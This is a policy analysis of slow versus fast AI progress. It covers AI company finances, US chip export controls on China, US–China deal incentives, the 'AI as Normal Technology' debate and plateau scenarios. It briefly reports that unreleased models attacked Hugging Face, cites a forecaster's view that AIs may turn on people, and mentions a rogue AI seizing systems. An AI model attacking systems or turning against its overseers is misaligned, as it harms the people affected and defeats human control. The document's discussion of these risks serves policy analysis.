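Schwartz could redirect DARPA's money within a year or two because Congress provided it annually. Today private investors pay for most of the race, and companies have promised to buy computing power years in advance. Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is more than 300 times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing, adjusted for inflation.

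Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It grew by about 47 percent over the previous quarter, compared with about 144 percent the quarter before. Even the slower rate would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, so the filing is not evidence of a downturn. But it can be used to work out how much the company depends on growth. If revenue is multiplied by r every quarter, total revenue over the next n quarters, in billions of dollars, is

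17 × (r + r² + … + rⁿ).

| Growth per quarter | Time until total revenue reaches $895 billion |
|---|---|
| 47% | 2 years |
| 10% | Almost 5 years |
| None | 13 years |

Anthropic also has other costs, so it would need longer than this to pay for everything. Whether it could keep up would depend on when the payments fall due and how much new capital it could raise. On the slow path, a company might have to pay for chips it had ordered when it expected much more capable AI.

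Kokotajlo argues that spending cannot grow at its recent pace for long. The largest training run cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million in 2020, and costs rose about 300-fold over the next five years. Another 300-fold increase by 2030 would make a single run cost up to $500 billion. If AI has not transformed the economy by then, Kokotajlo expects "a bit of an AI winter".

A company in this position might race harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it owes $100 billion and its existing business will bring in $80 billion. If it rushes out a risky new system instead, it has a 40 percent chance of making $150 billion and a 60 percent chance of making only $20 billion. The gamble brings in $72 billion on average, which is less than the $80 billion from the existing business. But that $80 billion would all go to creditors, while the gamble gives shareholders a 40 percent chance of $50 billion.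 Shareholders gain from the risk because the creditors bear most of the loss. No one knows whether an AI company would behave this way.

A company might have to cut back instead. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Such contracts are the easiest to drop, but dropping them would probably leave a company with less compute for research. It might try to race first and make cuts only when investors refused more money. Companies with large profits from other businesses could wait longer, and might buy the others' chips cheaply. The race would then have fewer competitors, which usually makes it safer in Armstrong's model, but the chips would still exist.

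Governments could also replace some of the lost funding. After the deficit law cut DARPA's budget, Reagan's missile defence programme, which was exempt from the cuts, took over part of the cost of the parallel computers. By 1992 it had contributed $209 million. If private investors lost interest in AI today, the military might pay for some of the work, and it would be more likely than investors to choose projects for their value against China.

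### What a downturn would do to safety

People who warn about AI could lose money and credibility in a downturn. Benjamin Todd has pointed out that many AI safety donors have wealth that rises and falls with AI shares, so their donations could shrink just as the public decided the danger had been exaggerated. New laws might be harder to pass for some years. Safety researchers employed by AI companies could lose their jobs, and outside evaluators such as METR could lose access to the companies' models.

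This is conjecture, because AI safety had almost no funding in the 1980s for a downturn to reduce. Those who lost credibility then were mostly people who had promised too much. That is not entirely reassuring, since many of today's warnings include the same prediction as the promises, that AI will soon be extremely capable. If the prediction failed, the public might not distinguish people who had feared such AI from those who had looked forward to it.

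Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility feared that Strategic Computing would lead to autonomous weapons. According to Roland and Shiman, the group had faded from public view and turned to other concerns by the time of the deficit cuts. That was before Schwartz gave up on AI, so disappointing results probably weren't the reason it faded. DARPA did not produce the weapons the group had feared, but the concern was not foolish. Campaigners took it up again in 2012, and governments are now drafting rules.

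Others argue that a downturn would help safety, because it would provide more time and make talent cheaper to hire. Kahn thought in the early 1980s that the previous round of cuts had left the United States with good computer researchers who lacked funding, so talent can outlast a slump. By 1988 DARPA estimated that Strategic Computing had helped to produce 100 doctorates in computer science. Safety organisations could also rent idle chips for experiments they cannot afford now. Nobody has data on whether this would happen, and some researchers would leave the field or the country, as some scientists had left Britain before Alvey drew them back.

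Lower salaries let safety organisations hire more people only if their budgets fall by less than salaries do. If donations fall by 60 percent and salaries by 30 percent, they can hire only 57 percent as many people as before (0.4 ÷ 0.7). If donations fall by 10 percent and salaries again by 30 percent, they can hire 29 percent more. Donors who want to fund hiring in a downturn would therefore have to sell some of their AI shares while the shares are still rising.

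## US chip controls on China over a longer period

In the 1980s the United States responded to competition from Japan by funding its own research. It is now also trying to slow China down by controlling who can buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. The benefit of these controls depends on how soon AI becomes decisive, because China is meanwhile building its own chip industry.

### How the controls work

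The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes an uneven but steady expansion of the controls since October 2022. Other restrictions cover the equipment and supplies used to make chips. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale of the most advanced chip-making machine to China, and in December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

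Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad, which American law did not forbid. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, was looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres in early November.

The rule of 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a large training run needs. Data centres that already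 exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American buyers.

BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on chip exports. That same week, Moonshot gave up a plan to use chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

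Some gaps remain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a company could also in principle rent from many small, unconnected sites. Such sites would be poorly suited to training a large model but tolerable for running models for customers.

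### A three-year and a twelve-year horizon

A control that delays China by several years is most useful if decisive AI arrives within those years. Comparing arrival at the end of 2029 (three years from now) with arrival at the end of 2038 (twelve years from now) shows how much the timing matters.

The result also depends on when Chinese factories can make advanced chips in quantity with Chinese machines. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts this in the mid-2030s for the older of two types of machine, so the example uses the end of 2035. The other numbers are assumptions. Without controls, China would have half as much compute as the United States. With them it has a tenth, until its own machines are in use. The ratio then doubles every two years:

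China's compute ÷ US compute = 0.1 × 2^(years since domestic machines ÷ 2), up to a maximum of 0.5.

| Chinese machines in large-scale use | China's compute relative to the US, end of 2029 | End of 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| End of 2035 | 10% | 28% |
| End of 2038 | 10% | 10% |

If AI becomes decisive in 2029, the controls leave China with a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have, whether the machines arrive in 2030 or 2035. If AI becomes decisive in 2038, the controls leave China with more than half of the compute it would otherwise have if the machines arrive in 2035, and no longer make any difference if they arrive in 2030.

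A government that expected slow progress might therefore prefer to sell chips now and stop later. Suppose the United States sold chips freely until the end of 2035, China built no chip industry in the meantime, and American compute then grew by 50 percent a year. By the end of 2038, American compute would be 3.4 times its level at the cut-off. China would have only the chips it had already bought, giving it 15 percent as much compute as the United States, about half the share that early controls leave it.

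But this plan has serious problems. If AI arrived in 2029 after all, China would have five times as much compute as under early controls. Chinese companies would also expect the cut-off and could stockpile before it. In the last months of 2024, they stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before restrictions took effect, according to Epoch AI. China would also have worked on its own chip-making machines without the controls. Its government made advanced ones a national goal in 2015, seven years before the first of the recent chip controls.

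It makes more sense to treat chips and chip-making machines differently. A chip sold in 2027 will be obsolete or broken by 2038, but a factory can use a machine for many years, and engineers can take it apart to learn how it works. Controls on chips work immediately, while controls on machines take longer to matter but delay the date the whole example depends on, when neither kind of control works any longer. If AI is late, the United States could relax chip controls and lose fairly little, but relaxing machine controls would bring that date forward.

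### When China could make its own advanced chips

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make 7-nanometre-class chips if the factory exposes the same layer several times. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 but has no commercial EUV machine.

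The AI Futures Project based its forecast on ASML's history, using two methods. The first uses the 23 years the industry took to go from starting commercial development of EUV in 1997 to large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, or to 2021, when Chinese work on EUV became serious, gives 2038 to 2044. The second method compares a Chinese prototype from 2025 with similar machines that ASML had between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before large-scale production, which gives 2037 to 2039. For DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, the two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038.

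These are starting points based on one company's experience, as noted in the forecast. Chinese engineers have some advantages that ASML lacked. They know which approaches failed, they have hired former ASML staff, and their prototype contains parts from old ASML machines. But their suppliers are less experienced, and one missing component can delay the whole machine.

Others expect DUV machines sooner. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports a forecast by analysts at the bank UBS, who also think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government wants an EUV machine to produce chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic.

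| Forecast or target | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale in the mid-2030s | 5-nanometre chips at commercial scale in the late 2030s |
| UBS | Machines in high-volume production between 2028 and 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Patel | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Chinese government | | First chips in 2028 |

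Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so even if Patel is right about 2030, China could still be a decade away from making EUV chips in quantity. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave an 80 percent probability to the question *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023), but a company can market a machine long before factories rely on it.

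The evidence on DUV is stronger. TrendForce cites a plan to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. China was importing about 45 a year in the early 2020s, so 20 would be a substantial start if they work well enough for factories to use them. The end-of-2035 date could therefore be several years too late for 7-nanometre chips, although it looks early for anything better. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives reason to doubt announcements in general. Claims of Chinese 5-nanometre capability have circulated for years and turned out to be false, and China made its 7-nanometre chips with ASML machines it had stockpiled.

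Slow AI progress would probably also push these dates back. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with lithography research, for example through better simulations and automated laboratories, and China would get less of this help on the slow path. Weaker demand for AI chips would also make lithography machines less profitable. The table above includes neither effect, so it probably overstates how much China gains from a long delay. But the Chinese state has other reasons to want the machines. A national fund plans to invest $48 billion in the chip industry in its current phase, and its targets include lithography.

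### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chip-making

Chinese factories had little reason to use Chinese lithography machines while they could get better foreign ones. SMEE, a Chinese company, built a prototype 90-nanometre machine in 2011 but has sold almost none. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". By 2025 SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of processors, was testing a more advanced domestic machine. The testing matters because toolmakers improve their machines by working with factories that use them every day, as ASML did with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

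Sales of chips show the same shift. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapsed over the same period. Software may also shift toward Huawei's chips. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on them and had to return to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent its own engineers. Huawei learns what to fix from every such attempt, and developers with a free choice of chips would not have made these attempts.

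It is difficult to say how many years the controls have saved China in building an independent chip industry, because the government wanted one anyway. They probably affected Chinese chip buyers more than the state. The controls gave companies a commercial reason to accept worse domestic chips for a while, which public money had failed to provide.

### Few chips, but models only months behind

For now Chinese output is very small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia will sell. Even that output relies on stockpiled foreign memory, which will run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least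 2030.

On optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030. How this compares with Nvidia's output depends on American demand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028. If Nvidia's output then kept growing as fast as before, Huawei's would equal only 3 or 4 percent of it in 2030. If slow AI progress made investors stop expanding and Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, Huawei's would equal 12 to 18 percent. China can thus catch up partly because the United States slows down, and that could begin well before 2035.

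Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. According to Epoch AI, they have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), gives the smallest gap. On 3 December, 93 days had passed since a public American model first reached the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

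Raschka's method leaves out models that American companies have not released, so the true gap is wider. The gap also varies by skill. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was significantly worse than the best recent models at cyberattack tasks, although by Raschka's measure it was only 95 days behind at release.

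Access to American technology explains part of the contrast between chips and models. Nanos and his co-authors estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. They cite trade statistics in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, although some of these servers are ordinary ones. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that in July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned chips and distilling American models to build Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Renting chips was legal at the time.

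This makes the new rule a useful test. Suppose losing remote access doubled the time between Moonshot's major releases and cut its progress to half the American pace. Its lag would grow by six months every year, from about three months now to 21 months at the end of 2029. The real increase would probably be smaller, because Moonshot can learn from American models and the best researchers would look for ways to use less compute. But even half that increase, nine months, would be large over three years.

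The same calculation is of little use for predicting 2038. If Chinese chips became plentiful in 2035, Moonshot could return to its old pace and then narrow the gap by copying the leaders. A lag that took nine years to build up might shrink in one or two, because a follower that knows what works mainly needs the hardware to do it.

### Compute for running AI

Supporters of the controls can answer that compute matters over any time horizon, because it limits how much a country can use AI as well as how good its AI is. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the best model, but *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after announcing it, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

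The same limit would apply to automated research, even if Chinese models were as good as American ones. A Chinese company with a model as good as Agent-4 but a tenth of OpenBrain's compute could run 30,000 copies instead of 300,000, and would have a tenth as many chips for experiments.

Deployment may matter even more if advanced AI arrives late. The advantage would then come less from reaching a threshold first and more from years of use across the economy, and each year without enough chips would cost Chinese companies revenue they could have spent on the next model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's chip shortage will worsen because its demand is growing exponentially. It warns that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.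 An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's whole output this year.

This is a good argument for the value of compute, but it does not show that controls can keep compute scarce for twelve years. Chinese chips can also end the shortage of compute for serving customers, possibly before they end the shortage for training. Producing a model's answers depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, where Huawei is less far behind. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its total chip output in 2028 would have about 1 percent of the arithmetic capacity of Nvidia's but 3.2 percent of the memory bandwidth. At likely prices, Huawei's best chip of 2026 offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

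Moonshot has also found a way around part of the problem by publishing its models' weights, which lets companies elsewhere run them on their own chips. This spreads Chinese AI without using Chinese compute, but it does not give China more AI researchers.

### Whether a smaller gap makes a deal easier

As the gap narrows, neither country can count on winning, which could make both more willing to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles with several warheads only once both had them. But in a close race, both sides also have more incentive to take fewer precautions, as in Armstrong's model, so parity is dangerous if it does not lead to an agreement.

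An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Victory is worth 1, and defeat and disaster are worth 0. While the United States has a clear lead, it has a 90 percent chance of winning a race that avoids disaster, but the chance of disaster is 30 percent. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the United States and 0.07 to China. A deal that shared the benefits equally and cut the risk of disaster to 10 percent would be worth 0.45 to each, so China would accept it but the United States would refuse.

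At parity, let each side's chance of winning be 50 percent and the risk of disaster also 50 percent, because both are cutting corners. Racing is now worth only 0.25 to each, and both prefer the deal. They may still fail to reach one, since neither can be sure the other will comply. If they succeed with probability q, the overall risk of disaster is

0.1q + 0.5(1 − q).

The risk under parity is lower than the 30 percent risk in the unequal race only if q is more than one half. *AI 2040* gives its own deal at most a 20 percent chance. If q is 20 percent, parity would raise the risk in this example to 42 percent.

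However, the leader can have reason to accept the deal before the two sides reach parity. Even with a 90 percent chance of winning, it should prefer the deal if it thinks racing carries more than a 50 percent risk of disaster. Kokotajlo holds roughly this view. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he says that AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which he says are far less dangerous to the country that owns them. He prefers the comparison with the Second World War, when a common danger led American and Soviet staffs to plan together before their countries were equals, even though the two countries had been on bad terms and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project.

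Both countries are preparing for a race that lasts well beyond the next three years. The BIS announcement calls the United States the global leader and presents the new rule as protecting national security. Morrison Foerster sees the controls as part of a long economic and military struggle, and Nanos and his co-authors write that "The Intelligence War has begun". In China, a group of prominent academics and chip executives called the creation of a Chinese ASML "an urgent issue" for the government. They proposed that the national plan to 2030 set a target of a trial production line for 7-nanometre chips that uses only Chinese equipment. Huawei plans to make denser chips without EUV by stacking layers of circuits, first in smartphone chips from 2026 and then in AI chips from 2030.

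Events after Kimi K3 support the pessimistic view of parity. The model came close to the American leaders in July 2026 and drew an accusation of theft. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes rising tension between the two governments. Four months later the United States tightened its controls. This was one episode, and the two sides were not equal in compute, so it cannot show how they would behave if both believed they might lose. They might not even agree on when they had reached that point, since estimates of the gap for 2026 range from three to eight months.

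The United States could offer to relax the controls and sell China chips in return for inspections. Unlike smuggled chips, legally sold ones would come with customer records that inspectors could use later. Kokotajlo's list of useful policies includes either enforcing the controls or repealing them, which makes sense if weak enforcement mainly supplies China with chips that nobody can trace. But the offer loses its value as China learns to make its own chips. If that happens around 2035 and dangerous AI arrives in 2038, the United States will have to make the offer years before most politicians see a need for it.

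## Planning for slow progress: "AI as Normal Technology" and plateau scenarios

Politicians who see no urgent danger from AI will want a plan for a world in which progress is slow. The best-known is by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool that people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs or drastic government intervention, not because they think it is unimportant.

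### Why the effects would take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A hospital that wants AI to help with diagnosis has to wait for a suitable product, satisfy regulators, and change how its doctors work. A better model does not shorten this process much.

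Suppose, for illustration, that a new capability takes two years to develop, three years to turn into products and 15 years to spread through the economy. If AI made research ten times as fast, development would take about ten weeks, but the whole process would still take just over 18 years instead of 20. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that their view would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. They therefore want governments to worry less about how fast capabilities advance and more about how people use them.

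This argument works better for hospitals than for AI companies. A company that uses AI in its own research is both the developer and the customer, so the three years and the 15 years almost disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI does harm in deployment, not development. But OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that internal use is a form of deployment, but rules for deployment would then have to apply inside the companies, where outsiders see least.

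### Resilience and wide access instead of restrictions

Slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and propose resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the economy but thought the risks of AI justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies can sell. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

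Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software security. Programs that search for vulnerabilities have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them to great effect because they had better access to the systems being tested. The early years of the internet were still painful, and 15-year-olds brought down major websites, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. They would guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

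"AI as Normal Technology" argues that restrictions on AI would probably not work for long. According to the paper, AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors could focus on, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and then paid access to companies' own models. If someone found a much cheaper way to train AI, the restrictions would fail all at once, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

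Whether AI has a physical bottleneck depends on the danger. Running a published model takes little hardware compared with training one, so the objection to restrictions is strong for hacking and biological attacks. Automating AI research, however, takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories make. A delay of a few months also matters much more during a takeoff than when progress is slow. The case against restrictions is therefore much stronger if progress is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, than if there is the takeoff their opponents fear.

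Resilience also requires more from a government. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, but protecting hospitals, schools and power grids requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the federal government is not known for doing this well. Slow progress would give officials more years to build these defences, but there would be fewer frightening events to prompt them to start.

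### Whether the two camps can compromise

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that is unsure who is right would find it hard to combine their policies with those of the *AI 2027* side. Their main reason is that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, if licences left the best AI with a handful of companies, those companies would gain power, and the people who defend power grids would lose a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject numerical estimates of AI risk, so in their view policymakers can't simply weigh the two futures by probability, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay.

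This is a good argument against half-hearted restrictions, such as a partial ban on open-weight models, which would do much of the harm of a full ban and stop few attackers. It is a poor argument against measures that produce information, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not use it that way. They say both camps support transparency rules, audits, and safe harbours for outside researchers who test AI for dangers. They call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

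*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of the original essay's claims. These include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can stay safe by controlling AI without aligning it, and that governments should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

Both sides can point to evidence on the speed of adoption. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 and 800 million by late 2025, according to *AI Scenarios 2030*, so people do not wait decades to try a new tool. But asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller step than letting it run a hospital, and these figures are weak evidence of how soon organisations will take the larger step.

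The AI Futures Project has the better case on preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to plan beyond the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today but not superintelligent. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully prepare for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. People in 1780 lost little by not planning for electric power, because they had about a century to prepare for it. But if AI went from automated research to superintelligence in a year, people who waited for the next stage to become visible would have almost no time to prepare. The underlying disagreement is about whether such a jump is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that possibility, so they see no harm in waiting.

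### Scenarios that include a plateau

Planners can avoid choosing between these views by writing several scenarios and looking for policies that work in all of them. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues did this in *Advanced AI* (2025) for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They reduced a list of 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. According to the Centre's account of the method, the team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the resulting stories with 20 outside experts. It chose not to give probabilities.

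The slowest scenario, "Plateau", reaches a turning point in 2027. The leading company, short of data and investors, bets on one last training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives the story two endings:

- **A bright winter.** The run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash and many start-ups fail, but cheap open models remain, doctors and office workers have time to adapt, and by 2029 most people regard AI as just another tool.
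- **Decentralised mayhem.** The run succeeds. Four months later a rival publishes a comparable model, and in December 2027 outsiders remove its safeguards. Hackers use the copies against small companies and local governments. The United States, the EU and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but nobody can recall the ones already online.

The second ending is a warning that slow progress on average does not rule out a harmful jump. It does not settle whether governments should restrict open models or build better defences, because in the story they have done neither in time. It also does not show that open models usually lead to disaster. The team said it left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more for planning, not because a harmless outcome was unlikely.

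The team also discarded, with less justification, futures in which the United States and China race over AI that cannot automate research. It thought governments would not treat such AI as a national security priority. But the American, British and Japanese governments competed over AI like this in the 1980s, although they spent far less than the $10 billion projects in the team's definition of a race. A planner who used only these five scenarios would never test a policy against a race over AI that cannot automate research.

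Hobbs and colleagues built their OECD scenarios from published research, interviews with nine experts and extrapolations of METR's time horizon. They too declined to give probabilities.

| OECD scenario | Assumption | Software tasks AI completes half the time, mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Task length levels off at twice its 2025 value | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
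| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month | DNA sequencing |

*AI Scenarios 2030* puts AI's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. That is three times the level at which progress stops in the first scenario. This rules out a stall in software skills at the 2025 level, but not a later one. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. It would therefore be better to define a plateau by how slowly AI improves than by a fixed level of ability, which can be out of date by the time it is published.

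The OECD paper offers little policy advice beyond recommending that governments consider the whole range of its scenarios. Its stall scenario is awkward to use in planning for a slowdown because the stall can result from technical limits, lost investment, public caution or deliberate policy. If technical limits are the cause, a government may have nothing to restrain, but if its own policy is the cause, lifting that policy could bring back rapid progress.

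The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has two scenarios in which progress slows after 2028. They have the same low score for capability but very different results, so slow capability growth doesn't guarantee little harm. In "Slow Burn", defences mostly keep pace with attacks and organisations give AI little autonomy, but investors cut back on safety research and institutions risk being caught off guard by a later breakthrough. In "Open Frontier", open-weight models nearly catch up with the best models, many countries and companies can compete, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

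These British scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can use them to test policies. They therefore cannot show that one policy works better than another. Officials have to add the policy and judge its effects themselves.

### Which measures help in both worlds

For *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations rated more than 40 policies for Europe on urgency, difficulty and performance in each of five scenarios, and kept 20. The Centre warns that a measure can be essential in one scenario and counterproductive in another.

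Hiring AI experts into government did well in almost every scenario. The Centre illustrates the need with a Dutch advisory council that took three and a half years to write a 500-page report on AI. The report, published three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, did not mention large language models. The value of other policies depends more on the pace of progress. Common European rules for selling AI products are most valuable when progress is slow or a few companies dominate, because countries then gain more from using AI than from inventing it. An agency for risky research is less important if progress plateaus.

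The German appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* divides its proposals more sharply, into 19 measures that make sense at any pace and 12 that prepare for continued or accelerated progress. Unlike the other groups, the institute gives probabilities of 5 percent for a plateau, 50 percent for the current pace and 45 percent for acceleration. Its *Preparing for the Age of AI*, which experts last reviewed in August 2026, applies these figures to the next 36 months, so readers can infer little from them about a plateau that begins in 2031.

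The table sorts some common proposals by their likely effects.

| Measure | If progress is slow | If AI soon automates research |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, audits, safe harbours | Expose faulty products and fraud | Warn officials of danger inside companies |
| AI experts in government | Better rules and purchases | Officials can judge a company's claims quickly |
| Stronger computer security for hospitals and power grids | Fewer successful attacks | The same, and fewer systems for a rogue AI to seize |
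| Equipment for inspecting data centres | A modest cost with little benefit | Makes an international limit possible |
| Common rules for selling AI products | Faster and cheaper adoption | Little effect on the main danger |
| Publishing the weights of the best models | Cheap access and more competition | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Licences that limit the best AI to a few companies | Less competition and weaker defenders | May delay dangerous systems |

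The policies in the first three rows are easy to support because neither forecast makes them a mistake, though companies must employ people to write reports and agencies must read them. The forecasts favour different policies in the last two rows. Wide access is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's plan but could be disastrous if their forecast is wrong, while licences could be a mistake if it is right.

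Some lists of low-regret measures include disputed ones. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* covers transparency, verification and resilience, but also extending the American lead over China to buy time. Whether a government would regret extending the lead depends on more than the pace of AI, because the export controls that protect it also encourage China to build its own chip industry. Narayanan and Kapoor think export controls are a modest intervention but do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

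### What preparation is worth

A simple sum explains why people who doubt that AI will soon be dangerous might still prepare for it. Let L be what a measure loses if progress is slow, S what it saves if progress is fast, and p the chance of fast progress. The measure is worth taking if

pS > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(L + S).

With invented values of L = 1 and S = 20, the measure is worthwhile if the chance of fast progress is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Many forecasters now put the chance far higher. But this calculation assumes that the measure does no harm beyond its cost, that the government must decide now, and that a mistaken warning has no later consequences. The table changes some of these assumptions, again with invented numbers.

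| Case | Loss if slow | Saving if fast | Worth it if the chance of fast progress is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap preparation | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| A false alarm also damages credibility | 3 | 20 | 13% |
| Government must renew the preparation three times | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| The measure does harm in a slow world | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| It does harm and has a one-in-four chance of working | 10 | 5 | 67% |

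The last two rows show Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to restricting AI. They think restrictions would have large downsides in a normal world and would gain only a few months in any other. If they are right on both points, a 45 percent chance of rapid progress would not justify the restrictions, although it would easily justify the measure in the first row. A low threshold for preparing in general therefore doesn't justify every measure described as preparation.

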